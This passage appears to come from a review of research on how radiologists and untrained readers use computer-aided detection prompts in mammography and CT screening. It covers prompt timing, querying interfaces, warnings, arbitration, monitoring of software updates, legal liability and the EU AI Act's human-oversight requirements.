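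Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested three ways of showing prompts to students with no training in mammography. Kunar pasted pictures of four real tumours onto normal mammograms, so that 100 of the 1,000 images in each condition contained a cancer. The prompts were red boxes, which enclosed the cancer in 60 of these images, marked the wrong place in 20 and were absent from the other 20. A quarter of the normal images also had a prompt.

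Each experiment had 20 participants and compared two of three conditions. In the first, the prompts were visible from the start. In the second, participants answered first and could then ask to see the prompts. In the third, the prompts always appeared after the first answer, as in sequential reading.

| Experiment | When the prompts appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | 26% | 30% |
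| 1 | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | From the start | 29% | No significant difference between the two conditions |
| 2 | Always, after a first answer | 21% | |

Participants who had the choice opened the prompts on 34% of images, and did not open them significantly more often when there was a cancer. They made fewer false alarms mainly because they never saw most of the false prompts. When they did open a false prompt, it misled them more often than false prompts did in the condition where prompts were visible from the start.

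Sequential reading reduced misses overall, but participants missed 11% of the correctly prompted cancers, compared with 6% when prompts were visible from the start. If the averages count every cancer equally, participants who saw prompts from the start missed about 4 of the 60 correctly prompted cancers and 25 of the other 40. With sequential reading, they missed about 7 of the first group and 14 of the second. The advantage therefore came from cases the software got wrong. If the software had correctly prompted 90 of the 100 cancers and participants had missed each kind at the same rates as before, they would have missed about 12 with prompts from the start and 13 or 14 with sequential reading.

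The participants hardly searched again once the prompts appeared, spending 1.3 seconds on the first look and 0.5 seconds on the second. Kunar suggests that they took any prompt, even one in the wrong place, as a sign that they had missed something. They did not have to say where the cancer was, so for some of the extra detections they may have reported a cancer without having found it.

Kunar recommends sequential reading as the default in all clinics, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from 20 students. Sequential reading may also have a drawback. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar cites, people searched less of the image on their first look when prompts would follow than when they had no software. The evidence conflicts, however, because readers in the earlier test on colon scans did slightly better on a first look before prompts.

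### What concurrent reading saves

Studies of radiologists reading CT scans show more clearly how each order affects reading time. In *CT colonography*, Taylor, Charman and colleagues had ten radiologists search colon scans for polyps. Concurrent reading was 2.9 minutes faster per scan than sequential reading, or nearly an hour over 20 scans. Sensitivity was similar for polyps of 6 millimetres or more, but sequential reading was more sensitive for smaller ones. According to Health Imaging's *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations*, the researchers were concerned by evidence from breast and lung imaging that concurrent prompts make readers less vigilant.

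*Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), a later study, was less favourable to concurrent reading. It reports that sequential reading significantly improved detection of both polyps and patients who had them. Concurrent reading raised sensitivity only for polyps of 5 millimetres or smaller, which are the least likely to be dangerous, and the gain was about 5 percentage points.

In a third colon study, sequential reading added two to six minutes to each scan and concurrent reading added none, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD boosts polyp detection on CTC for intermediate readers too*. The researchers thought concurrent prompts might bias readers towards the prompted findings.

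Results for lung CT also differ. Researchers in Verona found that radiologists detected more nodules with sequential than with concurrent reading but took significantly longer (AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*). Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues found comparable accuracy with both methods but shorter reading times with concurrent prompts (*Concurrent and Second-Read Computer-aided Detection (CAD) for Lung Nodules on Low-Dose CT*). Concurrent reading saved time in all four studies that measured reading time, but its effect on missed findings varied.

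Researchers can enforce the order of reading in an experiment, but a clinic depends on its readers to follow it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, describe about a month of observation during the British trial of ImageChecker and in everyday screening. Researchers had told readers to use the prompts only to direct their attention. One reader nevertheless said they would probably recall a woman with dense breasts because of a prompt. The reader said the finding did not look like a mass and that, without the prompt, "I'd probably let it go".

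Newer software can enforce part of the reading order, as PRAIM's safety net and MASAI's hidden prompts did, but it cannot ensure that the reader's first look is careful.

### Advice only on the spot the reader asks about

Another design gives advice only about places the reader has already noticed. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a workstation on which readers click on a suspicious spot. If ImageChecker has found something there, the screen shows its outline and a score for how likely it is to be cancer. In Kunar's on-request version, by contrast, one key press revealed whatever prompt the image had.

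Nine people tested the workstation: four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had learned to read mammograms. They read 120 Dutch screening examinations, 40 of which contained a mass that the original readers had missed. Each session mixed examinations with and without the software, so practice should not favour either reading condition. The researchers averaged sensitivity over the range in which a reader recalls no more than 10% of healthy women, and counted a cancer as detected only if the reader had located it.

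| Readers | Without software | Querying the software | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The gain across all nine readers was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the software. Reading time barely changed, rising from 85 to 86 seconds per examination.

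The last column gives the results when the researchers averaged each reader's unaided score for a finding with the software's score. The radiologists would have done slightly better using this average than weighing the software's advice themselves. The comparison involves only four people, but it fits Agarwal's finding that radiologists give an AI's opinion too little weight.

Querying cannot help with a tumour that the reader never notices, but this was rare in the test. On average, readers neither queried nor reported five of the 41 places where the software had correctly found a cancer. They also left about half of the 546 false findings hidden, which spared them many distractions. However, the readers knew roughly how many of the examinations contained cancer, and they were told to report at least one finding unless an examination was obviously normal. Both would encourage them to search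 more thoroughly than they would in a busy clinic. Samulski and colleagues suggest showing the most suspicious unqueried findings at the end as ordinary prompts.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested a similar idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls in images loosely modelled on mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports the results. Thirty students who saw ordinary prompts were more likely to miss a target when the software had missed it too, and this effect was stronger when 10% of images contained a target than when half did. Another 31 students saw the software's opinion only after selecting a spot. The software's misses did not affect these students' performance, and its opinion gave them a small but significant benefit when targets were rare.

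Kunar points out that Drew's team compared each system with no software, but not with the other system. The students in Drew's study also earned points for accuracy, which may have made them consult the advice more often than Kunar's participants. Hupse and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with querying and found querying more effective for masses, but they used a set where cancers were common, and their readers queried the system only to a limited extent. If readers rarely consult a system, most mammograms get a single unaided reading, so how often clinicians would use it matters as much as how well it works when they do.

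### A written message in place of a prompt

Prompts on an image draw the eye, which may be why people find them hard to disregard. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram. The 152 participants, none of them experts, each viewed 300 images, of which 30 contained a cancer. The software gave the wrong message on a third of the images, with and without cancer. Each of four groups saw different wording:

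| Message on suspicious images | Message on the other images |
|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Even without the prompts, participants still relied on the software. They made more false alarms when the message wrongly indicated cancer, and overall they missed more cancers when it did not indicate one. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest cancers, with no significant difference in false alarms.

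An explicit all-clear may therefore be riskier than showing no message. This matters for systems such as Vara, which labelled more than half of the examinations in PRAIM as normal. But each wording went to a separately recruited group, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. It is also unclear why the group whose only message was "Cancer Likely" missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it did not. No group worked without messages, so the experiment cannot show whether any wording was better than having no software.

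A display can also show how suspicious the software rates a finding. ImageChecker did this by using larger prompts for more suspicious findings. Readers recalled a higher proportion of cancers with large mass prompts than with small ones, but this was not true of calcification prompts. Gilbert and colleagues report that readers recalled 13 of 19 cancers with a large calcification prompt and 11 of 14 with a small one. Among normal examinations with only calcification prompts, they recalled 5 of the 11 with a large prompt and 2 of the 72 with a small one. These numbers are small, and researchers would have to vary the prompt size on the same finding to separate the effect of size from that of a more obvious finding.

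### Warning readers that the software errs

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested whether a warning protects people against wrong prompts. They ran three experiments, each with 40 participants who had no medical training. Half the participants read that the prompts were helpful, and half read a warning.

The first experiment used a mild warning that using the prompts incorrectly was likely to make participants miss a cancer. It had no measurable effect. In the second, the warned participants read that the prompts were often wrong, that people relied on them instead of searching properly, and that they should ignore the prompts. Compared with the group that read about benefits, they missed fewer cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place and made fewer false alarms on falsely prompted images. They did not miss significantly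 more of the correctly prompted cancers.

Half of the images in those two experiments contained a mass, compared with only 10% in the third. There, the strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. No warning in any of the experiments significantly reduced misses on cancers that had no prompt, the errors that had most troubled Alberdi's team.

The strong warning combined information about errors with an order to ignore the software, so the experiments cannot show which of the two worked. A clinic could not realistically give that order about software it had bought for its readers to use. Participants also kept responding to the prompts after reading the warning. Radiologists might respond differently because they are more skilled, but these experiments did not test either warning on them.

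### Arbitration and the choice of reader

Programmes with double reading already have a way to review doubtful recalls. Kunar suggests clinics consider sending cases to another reader or to arbitration when prompts appear after the first reading. Whether this is practical depends on the software. ImageChecker, at the settings in Gilbert's study, would send about 640 of every 1,000 women's examinations to a second person, compared with at most 15 for PRAIM's safety net.

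Patterson and Kunar describe a proposal by Ng and colleagues in which a person and an AI system read each case independently, and another person reads it if they disagree. This keeps the AI from influencing the first reader, but it can still influence the person who settles the disagreement. The archived British study and ScreenTrustCAD showed that arbitrators remove many of an AI's false recalls but can also reject correct ones. A programme could test whether arbitrators judge better when they do not know whether a person or the software raised the suspicion.

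Goldenberg and Peled suggested assigning readers according to the software's output, with experienced staff verifying positive results and less experienced staff considering negative ones. Patterson and Kunar object to this for mammography because, if less experienced readers rely more on the software, they are the most likely to miss a cancer that it has missed.

### Planted errors, feedback and updates

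Readers rarely see a cancer that good software has missed, so they have little chance to learn what one looks like. Alberdi and colleagues proposed adding fictitious cases with wrong software output to the normal workload, often enough to remind readers how the software fails. For someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year and would otherwise see two or three such cancers, one fictitious case a month would add 12 a year and increase their readings by 0.24%.

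Planting cases was proposed but not tested. It might keep readers alert, or it might just make them more willing to recall patients. The clinic would also need to withdraw each planted case before anyone tried to contact the patient.

Alberdi and colleagues also suggested tuning the software towards the cancers that people tend to miss. In the British trial, readers without prompts failed to recall a woman with cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings. ImageChecker had correctly prompted the cancer in only 314 of those 741. Readers who accepted every correct prompt and lost none of their own detections would still have made 427 of the 741 errors. Software with the same overall accuracy could help more if its misses overlapped less with readers' misses. The update to Transpara instead improved mainly on cancers that readers already detect.

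In ordinary practice, readers can learn fairly soon whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but they may wait years to hear about a cancer they missed. A clinic could correct this imbalance by showing readers each interval cancer among their own cases, together with the software's original output. There is little evidence on whether this would help, because the chest X-ray experiment in which feedback failed tested only short-term learning.

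Monitoring after an update involves a similar delay. If a new version missed 15% of cancers instead of 10%, a programme would need about 680 cancers with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 136,000 women per version, and the programme would also have to wait for missed cancers to surface. A change in how often the software raises suspicion is much easier to detect. If one version gave 10% of examinations its top score and the next gave 7.2%, about 1,600 examinations with each would be enough.

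Researchers can compare both versions even more quickly by running them on the same archived images, as they did with Transpara in Norway, but this measures only the software, not how readers adapt to it.

### Legal liability when a radiologist disagrees with AI

Fear of a lawsuit may also influence whether a reader overrules the software. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors view such disagreements. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer, and gave them different accounts of what AI had found.

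| AI's role in the case | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants saw the radiologist as more culpable for overruling a correct AI finding than for missing the same abnormality without AI. When the AI had also missed it, they were about as likely to side with the patient as when there was no AI.

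The participants read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The experiment also covered only missed disease. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to accept doubtful prompts, because a needless scan or recall is less likely to end in court than a missed cancer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said much the same about their own decisions. Legal pressure could therefore lead readers to dismiss fewer correct prompts but make more false recalls. No clinical screening study has measured this trade-off.

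### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It describes automation bias as a tendency to rely, or over-rely, on a system's output. Hospitals that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

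Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 states what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, but not which training or display achieves it. For each ability, studies of readers offer at least an indirect test:

| Ability that Article 14 requires | Closest test | Result |
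|---|---|---|
| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings to untrained participants, by Kunar and Watson | A mild warning had no effect; a strong one reduced misses only when cancers were common |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Error rates shown to 28 radiologists at RSNA meetings | They overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 points |
| Interpret the output correctly | AI probabilities shown to radiologists by Agarwal's team | No average gain in accuracy |
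| Disregard or override the output | Khoo's clinic study, in which readers could overrule any prompt | They overruled seven of nine correct prompts on cancers they had missed |

These results give little reason to expect that information, awareness and the power to overrule the software will prevent errors on their own. The duties may still help, because a reader who cannot override the software, or does not know its limits, is probably worse off.

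The evidence for arbitration is stronger, at least for reducing false recalls, as Taylor and Potts found when they pooled studies of double reading. The Act does not require arbitration in medicine. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces.
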